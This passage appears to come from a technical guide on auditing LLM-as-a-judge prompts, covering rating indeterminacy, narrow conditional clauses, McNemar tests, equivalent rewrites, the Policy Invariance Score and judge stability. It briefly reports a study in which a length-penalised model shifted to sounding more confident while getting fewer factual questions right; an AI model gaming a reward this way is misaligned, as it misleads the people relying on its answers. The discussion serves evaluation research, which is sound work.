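The second benchmark roughly halved the loss on helpfulness but did not reduce it in the worst case. This is a hard test because someone had chosen the edits to do damage. Wider coverage should work better against accidental losses. Teams should certainly label a random sample of the answers their judge will assess if they can.

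But with 100,000 pairs in the same proportions as the invented 1,000, agreement would still be 73% before and after the edit, with a smaller margin of error. To detect the shift, the team would need to compare the share of verdicts in each direction. Even then, an overall share can hide a shift that is mostly in one subject, such as the one on HarmBench, which was mostly in copyright.

Training creates a further problem, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When a team corrects a bias in a reward, such as a preference for long answers, the correction might remove the bias, move the pressure to another feature such as a confident tone, or make the reward worse. The paper proves that all three outcomes can give identical results on a fixed test distribution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. The test checks the reward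 only on the kinds of answer it contains, and the trained model may write other kinds.

They demonstrated the second outcome by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty had caused both problems.

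The proof shows what a fixed test can't guarantee, but it doesn't show how often such a test fails. It also matters much less for a team that uses its judge only to score existing answers and can sample its test set from them. For a judge that will supply training rewards, Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking the correction on answers that the reward has already influenced. The method that takes less computation is to have a model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one that scores highest, and measure the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the selected answers. A team could do this with the old and new versions of a judge prompt before training anything.

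### When more than one label is defensible

Collecting more human labels also assumes that each item has one right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when an item has more than one reasonable label. If a rater thinks a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic, but the form offers only those two options, the rater has to pick one. The recorded label then reflects both the rater's view of the comment and how the rater tends to resolve doubt. A judge model may tend to resolve doubt the other way, and would then disagree with the label even though its assessment of the comment is the same.

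The researchers compare this *forced choice* with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every reasonable option. They prove that forced choices alone do not, in general, determine the response sets, even if the raters make no mistakes. Across 11 rating tasks, judges selected using standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using measures that account for response sets.

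An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how this can reverse a choice between judges. In its dataset of online comments, one recorded option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers didn't know how many people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. They then measured how often each judge agreed with people on whether to allow or suppress a comment.

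| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better judge by standard agreement in every row, because the recorded labels were the same throughout. Both models were superseded long ago and the shares are assumptions, so the table is of little use for choosing a model. But it shows that which judge is better can depend on something not recorded in the labels.

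The same difficulty arises with two versions of one prompt. Suppose either verdict is defensible for 200 of 1,000 answers, and the human labels for these are split evenly between accept and reject. An edit to the rule for doubtful cases changes 80 of the judge's verdicts on them from reject to accept. About 40 now match the human label and about 40 no longer do, so agreement barely changes while the acceptance rate rises by eight percentage points. None of the 80 new verdicts is clearly wrong, but a model trained on them would learn a more permissive standard.

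Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't settle whether that standard is the right one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters an option such as "maybe" and telling them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. They also measure the difference between the share of items the judge puts in a category and the share people put there, which would show the eight-point rise directly. Once raters have marked the doubtful items, a team can check agreement on the clear ones and decide as a matter of policy how the judge should treat the rest.

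## Checking clauses that apply only to some subjects

Many rubrics need rules that apply only to particular subjects. The household assistant's rubric might require any answer that recommends a cleaning product to warn against mixing it with others. This rule needs a condition because the warning would be out of place in an answer about boiling eggs. *Test, then Route* (2026) gives a common pattern from deployed prompts: if a request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise, answer. Clauses can also modify one another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *exception rules*, which waive another rule in certain circumstances, from *conditional rules*, which make another rule stricter.

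Narrow criteria can work well. In one of the rubric sets that Roy and colleagues examined, each of the twenty criteria applied to about 3% of prompts on average, yet judges using that set matched human preferences 68.7% of the time, as often as with any other set. A reviewer therefore can't reject a clause just because it is narrow, and has to check how it affects verdicts on its own subject and whether it affects any others.

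### Why an overall figure can miss a narrow clause

Suppose an editor adds a clause that covers 1% of a team's items and reverses half of the verdicts on them. In the worst case, every reversal turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge's agreement with people falls by 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points. If the judge was right on 75% of these items, and right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to be reversed, agreement falls by only 0.25 points.

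A test set of 2,000 items is too small to show either fall. At 75% agreement, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097

or about one point, twice the size of the worst-case fall. The team would need 30,000 labelled items before 0.5 points equalled two standard errors.

High overall agreement is limited evidence that a judge correctly handles a clause that applies only to some subjects. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) applies the same formula to a medical judge that matched trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items, and gets a margin of error of 0.66 points. The study also reports agreement by task, language and type of criterion, which is more informative than a single figure. But a category as broad as factual accuracy can still hide how the judge handles a clause about one subject.

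The team can do better by running the old and new prompts on the same 2,000 items and looking only at the verdicts that changed. Suppose 5% change through noise alone, 50 in each direction. The clause covers 20 items and adds 10 flips, all in one direction. A standard test for a lean divides the difference between the two directions by the square root of the total number of flips:

z = (60 − 50) / √110 ≈ 0.95

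The usual threshold is 1.96. With a clause of this size, the test would reach it only about one time in six, and the team would need about 8,500 items for an even chance. A set of items on the right subject is far more efficient:

| Test set | Flips from the clause | Flips from noise | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 items on all subjects | 10 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 20 items on the subject | 10 | 1 | 3.0 |
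| 100 items on the subject | 50 | 5 | 6.7 |

The 2,000 items already include the 20 in the second row, but nearly all of the noise comes from the other 1,980. Labelling the test set by subject would therefore help. But a team that checks 50 subjects separately should expect two or three to pass the threshold by chance, so if 20 items give a suspicious result, the team would need to test more items on that subject.

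Rules for approving rubric edits can make the problem worse. Ding and colleagues treat an edit as preserving a benchmark if performance stays within a chosen tolerance. A clause can't lower agreement by more than the share of the benchmark it applies to. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a clause that applies to 1% of the benchmark would pass even if it reversed every verdict on its subject.

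A subject's effect on the overall rate also depends on its share of the test. If copyright requests had made up 1% of HarmBench instead of a quarter, the 39.6-point variation that Zhang found on them would have moved the overall rate by only about 0.4 points.

In a set of 200,000 training labels, the invented clause would cover 2,000 items and reverse 1,000 labels, which is only 0.5% of the set but half the labels on that subject. We don't know how strongly a trained model would respond. The model trained to sound more like speech learned brevity from only 240 pairs, but those pairs weren't mixed with other data, whereas the 1,000 reversed labels would be mixed with 199,000 others.

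### How well models apply conditions

No published experiment appears to have added a clause about one subject to a judge's rubric and measured the verdicts inside and outside that subject. Weng and colleagues found that judges changed some verdicts when an exception moved, but they acknowledge that their findings may not extend to policies with exceptions for particular domains. The case for checking these clauses separately therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on related results. The arithmetic shows what shifts a team could miss, but not how often real clauses cause them.

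The closest evidence comes from *SafePyramid*. Zhang, He and colleagues wrote policies for 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked judges to list every rule the chatbot had violated. The first version of each policy had about 16 standalone rules. The second added about 13 exception and conditional rules to these. The table shows how often a judge's list was exactly right.

| Judge | Standalone rules | With exceptions and conditions | With exceptions and conditions, one rule per call |
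|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 42.3% |

The judges' accuracy fell sharply when the policy contained exceptions and conditions, although that version was also nearly twice as long. Most of the loss disappeared when the judges assessed one rule at a time and the researchers had already gathered the relevant parts of the policy. The judges could evidently apply an exception when shown it directly, but had trouble finding and combining the right clauses in a full policy. A reviewer should therefore test a clause inside the complete prompt, because a clause that works in isolation may not work there.

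Many of the errors came from applying a clause too widely. In 43% of the GPT-5.5 exception failures that Zhang, He and colleagues sampled, the judge applied an exception whose condition wasn't met. In one case, an exception covered users who wanted only ethical reasoning about religious freedom and child welfare, not usable criteria for moderating content. The user asked one question about the ethics but also requested detailed criteria, and GPT-5.5 applied the exception because of the first question. Judges made similar mistakes with ordinary rules. One rule prohibited giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data, but GPT-5.5 ignored the word "exact" and found a violation in the vague advice to delete the data "after the event, perhaps".

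Unfamiliar terms caused a different problem. When the policies were rewritten around invented legal concepts in a third version, GPT-5.5's false alarms on conditional rules rose from 2% per case to 26%, partly because it listed the conditional rules themselves as violated instead of using them to tighten other rules. These policies also had about ten conditional rules each instead of seven, but that can't account for a thirteenfold rise. Clauses that rely on a company's own definitions may deserve extra testing for the same reason.

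The labels that *SafePyramid* treats as correct came from a majority vote of three models. Human experts reviewed a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the labels, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

Other studies suggest that models also apply conditions too narrowly. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models followed the long instructions that developers give to AI agents. The best twelve of the fifteen models satisfied 54% to 60% of plain requirements but only 35% to 42% of conditional ones. More than 30% of the errors on conditional requirements came from misjudging whether the condition held. Those models are now old, and they were following instructions rather than judging. *AGENTIF* also left out requirements whose condition wasn't met, so its scores count only failures to apply a rule when its condition was met.

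Models may also neglect a clause that goes against their default behaviour. *Harness-IF* (2026) reports that all twelve recent coding agents it tested complied less often with such rules. Their accuracy on those rules averaged 5.8 points below their overall accuracy. *LPG* (2026) describes a similar tendency in models that screen content, which can skim the policy and rely instead on the safety standards they learned in training.

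In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied an exception that depends heavily on context. They gave eight systems 300 posts containing slurs, including some that members of the targeted community used with pride. The second of two prompts added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For the systems that take their policy from the prompt, the definitions changed the stated reasons more than the decisions. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have overestimated how well the definitions worked.

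### Testing a clause inside and outside its scope

A reviewer can start by listing every condition in the prompt. Words such as "if", "unless" and "except" mark many of them, but a condition can also appear in a definition or follow from an exemplar, as the storage rule did in the egg example. For each condition, the reviewer writes down what triggers it, which other rule it changes and what standard then applies. Zhang, He and colleagues required all three for every exception in their policies, and excluded words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" from the added rules because two readers may interpret them differently. Roy and colleagues include a similar check in their audit, in which three judge models vote on whether each criterion has a clearly bounded scope.

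Next, the reviewer states the clause's intended scope and direction before seeing any results. The cleaning clause should only ever turn acceptances into rejections, and only when an answer recommends a product without the warning. That gives four groups of test items:

| Group | Example | Expected effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope, requirement unmet | Recommends bleach for bathroom mould, with no warning | Acceptances become rejections |
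| Inside the scope, requirement met | Recommends bleach for bathroom mould, with the warning | None |
| Just outside | Recommends scrubbing an iron pan with salt | None |
| Far outside | Explains whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer | None |

The second group is easy to forget, but without it a reviewer couldn't tell a judge that enforces the warning from one that has become harsher towards every answer about cleaning products. The third group tests whether the judge wrongly applies the rule to topics that are only related, as GPT-5.5 did with the deletion deadlines.

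The reviewer then runs the complete prompt with the clause and again with only that clause deleted, repeating both to measure noise. Comparing the new prompt with the previous version doesn't isolate the clause's effect if the editor changed anything else. Deleting the clause also shows whether it has any effect. Because of its training, a judge may already reject answers that lack the warning, in which case good results on the first group wouldn't show that the clause works.

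Small effects outside a clause's scope can matter more than large ones inside it, because far more items lie outside. Among 200,000 labels, the invented clause reverses 1,000 inside its scope. Changing 1% of the verdicts on the remaining 198,000 items would add another 1,980. A far group of 100 items can't rule this out, because even if none of its verdicts changed, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The far group should therefore be the largest. The ordinary test set of 2,000 items can serve, though even there a one-way effect of 1% would give a z of only about 1.8 against 5% noise.

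If the clause affects the wrong items, the reviewer needs to know whether the judge misread the condition or the requirement. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) offers a way to separate the two by giving a model a rule's condition without its action, so that the model can't select a rule merely because its action looks useful. A reviewer could do the same with the clause's condition on the test items and compare the model's answers with people's. The published prompt has the model answer no when the condition is ambiguous, which would make the clause look narrower than it is unless the judge prompt has the same default.

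The judge's explanations can provide further evidence. *AdaGuard* (2026) includes a five-point scale for how well a model handles exceptions. A model gets a 1 if it ignores an exception that matters to the case, a 3 if it notices the exception but doesn't check whether it applies, and a 5 if it evaluates every relevant exception. Policies with no exceptions automatically get a 5, so a reviewer should leave them out of the average. Chance and Chang's results suggest that a better score for the explanations still needs to be confirmed by the verdicts.

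Clauses can also interact. Deleting an exception has no effect if another clause waives the same rule, so both could seem unnecessary when the reviewer removes them one at a time. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because a policy with 13 exceptions and conditions has 78 pairs. It is reasonable to test only the pairs that modify the same rule or concern the same subject.

A clause that passes these tests does what its author intended. Someone who knows the subject, such as a pharmacist for a clause about doses, still has to decide whether the standard it sets is right.

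### Subjects that nobody thought to test

A reviewer can build test groups only for subjects they think of. The list of conditions helps with explicit clauses, but wording can affect a single subject without naming it. None of the criteria on HarmBench singled out copyright, so a reviewer would have had little reason to test copyright requests separately. The relevant feature could also be the language of the question or the user's profession rather than a subject.

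Reading a sample of changed verdicts can reveal some of these cases without human labels. Suppose a team runs the prompt with and without the invented clause on 20,000 unlabelled items. Noise changes about 1,000 verdicts and the clause changes 100. The affected subject makes up 1% of the items but about 10% of the changes, so a reviewer who reads 50 changed verdicts will find about five on that subject, compared with one at most if the changes were spread evenly across the items. The method works less well as the subject becomes rarer. If the clause covered one item in 10,000, the 20,000 items would include only about two relevant ones, and the reviewer would probably notice nothing.

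## Auditing a change by controlled comparison

A team can combine repeat runs, equivalent rewrites and tests of direction into one audit for every proposed edit. In the audit, the team compares the old and new prompts on the same items and keeps everything else fixed, so only the edit can cause a systematic difference.

1. Freeze the items, the version of the judge model, its settings and the program that reads its verdicts.
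2. Write down which verdicts the edit should change, in which direction, and what result would lead the team to turn it down.
3. Run each prompt twice on every item, during the same period.
4. Run at least two equivalent rewrites of the old prompt as controls.
5. Count the changes in each direction, first overall and then by subject and type of answer.
6. Read a sample of the items whose verdicts changed.
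7. Apply the rule from step 2.

### Fixing the judge and the plan

Running both prompts in the same period matters because providers update their models. When Weng and colleagues collected new data for their agent-safety judges, 24% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed between the strict and lenient policies, down from 32%. A team that compares a new prompt's verdicts with those stored last month could mistake such a difference for an effect of the edit.

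After a change of judge model, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores if only the zero point of the judge's scale has moved. If the ranking of the answers has changed, no single adjustment can restore the old order, and the team has to score the answers again. If a model update and a prompt edit are due at the same time, the team should audit them separately.

A judge model can still give different verdicts on the same input when its version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two fixed-version judges compare each pair of answers ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%, depending on the order of the answers.

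Writing the plan before the main runs prevents the team from choosing its standard after seeing the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded their main measure and their test for an effect before their main runs, but added a plan for multiple comparisons about 70 minutes after the first judge's full results were in. They disclose this, so readers can give the later plan less weight.

A plan can also fail to anticipate what happens. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, had a rule that assumed the judge would be applied in one way. The researchers ended up with two ways, and a reversal in the ranking of models held under only one. They reported both results, which is sensible when a rule turns out to be ambiguous.

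### Establishing that a rewrite is equivalent

A control rewrite is useful only if it requires the same judgement as the original. Weng and colleagues had three annotators check this on six dimensions. The table applies those dimensions to invented edits of the household assistant's rule about medicines. Under the original rule, the judge must reject an answer that states any amount not repeated from a label the user supplied, and must also reject when in doubt.

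| Dimension | Edit that would break equivalence |
|---|---|
| Strength of the obligation | "Reject the answer" becomes "consider rejecting the answer" |
| Scope | "A medicine" becomes "a prescription medicine" |
| Exceptions | The answer may repeat an amount from any label |
| Burden of proof | An amount counts as matching the label unless the user disputes it |
| Default in doubtful cases | "If you cannot tell, reject" becomes "if you cannot tell, accept" |
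| Implied threshold | "States how much to take" becomes "states a dangerous amount" |

The three annotators marked each of the six dimensions as preserved, weakened or broken. They gave an overall judgement only afterwards, so that it wouldn't influence these ratings. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three marked all six as preserved. 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and a model redid the rest until they passed.

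This demanding standard may still let some differences through. The annotators also rated 30% of the rewrites that were supposed to change the policy's meaning as preserving all six dimensions. Weng and colleagues take the other 70% as evidence that those rewrites worked as intended. For the 30%, either the rewriting model made no real change or the annotators missed it, and we can't tell which from the ratings. If the annotators missed many changes, some of the rewrites that passed as equivalent probably contain small changes too.

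Bellibatlu and colleagues instead rely on a program to check that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, give each answer the same meaning, use the vocabulary of their task and aren't near-duplicates. All of their instructions passed. But "Is every factual claim correct?" and "Is the main factual claim correct?" would probably pass too, although they set different standards. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove equivalence. They also had models check the pairs. The models approved every pair, but the paper gives this result no weight because they consulted the generator and the equivalence tests instead of judging the pairs independently.

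A team without three annotators could adapt a method from *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which studies rewritten complaints rather than rubrics. In that paper, two models that didn't know the decisions listed every factual difference between a complaint and its rewrite, and rated whether each could reasonably change the outcome. Such a list gives a person specific points to check, unlike a model's bare statement that the two versions are equivalent.

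### An audit of 400 items

Suppose an editor shortens a judge prompt and records that no verdicts should change. The team runs both prompts on 400 answers, with these invented results:

| | New prompt accepts | New prompt rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt accepts | 222 | 18 |
| Old prompt rejects | 46 | 114 |

Running either prompt a second time changes 20 verdicts. From these counts, the reviewer can calculate three figures:

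excess flip rate = (46 + 18) / 400 − 20 / 400 = 16% − 5% = 11 points

net shift = (46 − 18) / 400 = 7 points

z = (46 − 18) / √(46 + 18) = 28 / 8 = 3.5

The excess flip rate shows that the edit affects the judge well beyond its own noise, but not whether the labels lean.

The net shift is the rise in the acceptance rate, from 60% to 67%. Noise doesn't need to be subtracted, because it is equally likely to change a verdict in either direction. If the judge accepts an answer with probability p under both prompts, a change from accept to reject and a change from reject to accept each have probability p(1 − p).

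The z value comes from *McNemar's test*, the same test for a lean that helps with narrow clauses. Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947. The test leaves out the 336 unchanged verdicts. If both directions were equally likely, 64 changes would split at least as unevenly as 46 to 18 less than once in a thousand times, so the lean is almost certainly real. A 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from 3.1 to 10.9 points.

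A shift can have a high z value and still be small. In *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt false answers from the text they receive, one change of prompt made DeepSeek-V3 adopt 22 more false answers and drop 5 others. That split would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002), but the net shift over 902 items is only 1.9 percentage points.

Researchers also use McNemar's test to compare accuracy, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does, by counting the items that only the old prompt gets right and those that only the new prompt gets right. Suppose people agree with 23 of the 46 new acceptances and 9 of the 18 new rejections. The new prompt then corrects 32 verdicts and makes 32 others wrong, so z is 0 for accuracy but 3.5 for direction.

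The team then splits the results by the length of the answer:

| Answers | Items | Reject to accept | Accept to reject | Net shift | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 200 | 34 | 6 | 14 points | 4.4 |
| 100 words or more | 200 | 12 | 12 | 0 points | 0 |

The whole shift comes from the short answers. Splitting the results by subject is also useful, but the subjects that matter may differ between judges. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, equivalent rewrites changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts mostly on records about unauthorised access, and Claude Haiku 4.5's mostly on records about privacy and operational risks.

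The control rewrites show how much the judge's verdicts change when only the phrasing changes. If one control raises the acceptance rate by half a point and another lowers it by one point, the edit's 7-point shift probably comes from content the editor removed or altered. If a control shifts the rate by 6 points, the judge is so sensitive to phrasing that the team can't attribute the edit's effect to its content. When a control changes 30 verdicts, its measured shift has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so small differences between controls could easily be chance.

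When reading the changed items, the reviewer should first set aside those that are probably noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a comparison of two models with nothing changed, and 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts differed. In the invented audit, noise could account for up to a third of the 64 changes. To filter it out using the four runs, the reviewer can read only the items on which the old prompt gave one verdict twice and the new prompt gave the other twice. It also helps to hide which prompt produced each verdict until the reviewer has decided which verdict fits the rubric.

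In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), researchers changed their judge's output format and told it to reason before giving its verdict. The judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations. No single kind of change dominated the other 24, so the researchers attributed them to noise. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the original prompt to measure the noise. Twenty-four changes are also too few to rule out a moderate lean in one direction, since a 16-to-8 split would give a z of only 1.6.

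### How many items, and how many tests

For the excess flip rate, Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of items needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≥ (1.96 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁)² / δ²

Here δ is the excess flip rate to detect, p₀ is the repeat noise, σ₀² is p₀(1 − p₀), and σ₁² is the same expression with p₀ + δ in place of p₀. With 5% repeat noise, detecting an excess of 5 percentage points takes 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477.

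Weng and colleagues call this formula conservative, but it assumes the repeat noise is known. The team needs about 335 items instead of 185 if it estimates that noise from one repeat of the same items and flips on the repeat are unrelated to flips under the edit. More repeats bring the number closer to 185.

The ability to detect a shift in one direction depends on the number of changed verdicts. *Judging the Judges* estimates that its McNemar tests needed roughly 40 to 50 items on which two versions differed. That is about right if the changed verdicts split 70 to 30, but a 60-to-40 split requires about 190. At the invented audit's 16% flip rate, the team would need about 1,200 items in total to detect that 60-to-40 split, which is a net shift of 3.2 points. With 400 items, it can reliably detect only shifts of about 5.5 points or more.

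Each additional breakdown of the results adds another chance of a false positive. *Judging the Judges* reports seven tests without correcting for their number. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold about 30% of the time.

One remedy is *Holm's procedure*, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies to its McNemar tests. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The first must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The correction makes changes harder to detect in small groups. If the 400 items cover eight subjects equally, each subject has about eight changed verdicts. Even if all eight moved the same way, the p-value would be 0.008, which is above the first threshold of 0.006.

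The team should therefore name one main test in advance, normally the net shift over all items, and treat patterns in the breakdowns as hypotheses to test on new items. *FutureBench*, for example, declares one comparison primary and the others exploratory. Bellibatlu and colleagues used Holm's procedure for their four main results. For the 87 judge-task combinations, they used the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg* method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, in this case to 10%. Of the 87, 68 passed, so around seven of those could be false.

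### Unreadable verdicts

Some outputs contain no verdict that the program can read, and how a team handles them can decide the result. Suppose the team started with 412 items, and the new prompt gave unreadable output on 12 that the old prompt had accepted. Leaving out those 12 gives the figures above. But if the live system treats unreadable output as a rejection, 30 verdicts move from accept to reject instead of 18. The net shift falls to 3.9 points and z to 1.8, so the shift is no longer significant.

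The main analysis should therefore use the same fallback as the live system, whether a retry, a rejection or leaving the item out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts readability and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability. The team should report the number of unreadable outputs under each prompt and recalculate the result with all of them counted each way, as Weng and colleagues did for Gemini.

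Leaving out items with unreadable output can bias the sample, because whether the output is readable may depend on the item. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced unreadable output for the same one of 80 items in all ten runs with the answers in one order. When the answers were swapped, all 80 items were usable.

### Setting the rule

A non-significant result isn't enough to pass an edit that should change nothing, because a small audit rarely detects a shift. The rule should require the whole confidence interval for the net shift to fall within a tolerance. The invented edit clearly fails a tolerance of 3 points, since its interval starts at 3.1.

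A smaller tolerance requires more items. With 5% noise and 400 items, even an edit with no effect would have an interval of about 2.2 points on either side of its estimate, so it could not meet a tolerance of 2 points. Narrowing the interval to 1 point on either side takes about 1,900 items.

For an edit meant to change verdicts, the rule needs a minimum shift for the items the edit targets and a maximum shift for the rest. If the editor had wanted to stop the judge from penalizing short answers, a rise of 14 points on those answers and none on the others could be a success. The team would then check the changed verdicts against human labels.

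### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a single number from 0 to 1, the *Policy Invariance Score*:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3C))

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of changes between the strict and lenient policies that go in the expected direction. C is the share of all flips that occur on clear records under equivalent rewrites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, E is 0.036, D is 1 and C is 0.31, so the score is 1 − 5 × (0.0144 + 0 + 0.093), about 0.46. The published score, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.47.

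The main objection is that Weng and colleagues chose the weights and the factor of 5 instead of deriving them from the harm each kind of failure causes. They acknowledge this for the weights and publish the components so that others can weight them differently. They also tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the four smaller judges, and GPT-5.4-mini ranked first under nearly all of them.

They set the factor at 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero. The factor affects the labels but not the ranking. The table shows the scores recalculated with a factor of 2.

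| Judge | Published score | Score with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 (moderate) | 0.88 (robust) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 (fragile) | 0.81 (robust) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 (fragile) | 0.79 (moderate) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 (unreliable) | 0.71 (moderate) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 (unreliable or fragile) | 0.61 to 0.76 (moderate) |

Weng and colleagues emphasise that the best and worst scores differ by a factor of more than 20. With the smaller multiplier, the factor is about 1.4.

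The components have problems too. C is a share of flips, so if a judge flipped only twice in the whole audit, and one of those flips was on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite, its C would be 0.5 and its score at most 0.25. This is why GPT-5.6-sol scores below GPT-5.4-mini, even though equivalent rewrites caused no flips beyond noise in GPT-5.6-sol. D ignores the number of changes, so a judge that changed only one verdict between the strict and lenient policies, in the right direction, would get the maximum D. The score is therefore a poor basis for a decision without its components.

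The *Judge Card*, a reporting template, is more useful. It records the model version and audit date, the policy, the items, the settings, the number of repeats and the repeat noise. It also lists the flip rates for each type of rewrite with their confidence intervals, the strict-to-lenient changes in each direction, the share of flips on clear cases and the unreadable outputs. The date and policy are essential because DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 in the later data and was 0.66 under a different policy.

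A Judge Card describes one judge under one policy, so to document an edit, a team would also need to record both prompts, the effect the editor expected, the net shift and the decision.

### Changing the answers instead of the prompt

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library of the same name from the research organisation RAND. The library keeps the rubric fixed and alters the answers. Some alterations should leave the verdict unchanged, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer version with the same content. Others should change it, such as a rewrite that clearly violates the rubric. People can review the altered answers before the judge receives them. When a model altered records of AI agents to add violations, reviewers had to correct 14 of 16.

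Dev and colleagues tested four judges, mostly on ten samples per benchmark. They conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% after a paraphrase. But they gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time on exact duplicates, so the low figures may have little to do with layout. The benchmark on national security and public safety showed the opposite pattern, with 73% to 83% after layout changes and 58% after a paraphrase.

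The harness can't show by itself what an edit to a rubric does, but a team could run it once with the original prompt and once with the edited one to check whether the judge still recognises answers that break the rules. In the 400-item audit, this could show whether the judge accepted the extra answers because it missed violations.

### Diagnosis by item response theory

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models use students' results to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the answers being judged in the place of students and versions of the judge prompt in the place of questions. For each version, the probability that an answer scores at least k is

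P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the answer's estimated quality, βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply that version separates better answers from worse ones. Suppose α is 2, and an answer has a quality of 0.5. If an edit lowers β₄ from 0.5 to 0.2, the answer's chance of scoring at least 4 rises from 50% to 65%. The model can thus separate a more lenient prompt, with lower values of β, from one that is worse at telling answers apart, with a lower α. Flip counts alone can't separate the two.

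Choi and colleagues' two tests don't use these values directly. One measures how much quality varies among answers with the same score under each version of the prompt, and requires this spread to be similar across versions. The other requires at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between answers. None of their seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. When GPT-4o scored summaries, it passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence.

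An edit that makes a judge uniformly more lenient might not change the spread within each score, so passing these tests is weak evidence that the edit did not shift scores in one direction. The tests also cover only typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. Choi and colleagues treat a reordered or fully reworded rubric as a new instrument that needs its own diagnosis. A reviewer with scored items could still fit the model to the old and new prompts together and compare their values of β.

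### What an audit cannot settle

An audit compares two wordings with each other, so it can't show which one is right. The old prompt in the invented example may have been too harsh on short answers, in which case the 7-point rise is an improvement. Human labels for the items whose verdicts changed can settle the clear cases. When either verdict is defensible, someone with authority over the policy has to choose.

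The results also apply only to the kinds of items in the audit. If one kind makes up 0.5% of the judge's work, a random sample of 400 will include two such items on average, with a 13% chance of including none. A team can deliberately add more of them, but must then weight them down when calculating the overall shift. Weng and colleagues oversampled ambiguous records, which make up about 10% of ASSEBench and half of their sample from it. The audit provides no evidence about languages, subjects or types of answer that the team left out, so the record of the decision should list them.

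## Choosing the judge: whether larger, newer or reasoning-trained models are steadier

If an audit shows that a judge is too sensitive to wording, a team may replace the judge instead of its prompt. Larger judges tend to repeat their verdicts more reliably, and several were less sensitive to rewording than smaller models from the same developer, though there are exceptions. Even a judge that is unaffected by cosmetic changes can still follow a biased instruction.

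### Larger models

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend a large, capable judge for important evaluations. They tested four changes to the labels or order of the score levels on four datasets. On average, GPT-4o changed 21% of its scores, DeepSeek-V3 25%, Mistral Small 26%, Qwen3-32B 30% and Qwen3-8B 35%. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, was steadier than the larger Qwen3-32B and almost as steady as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

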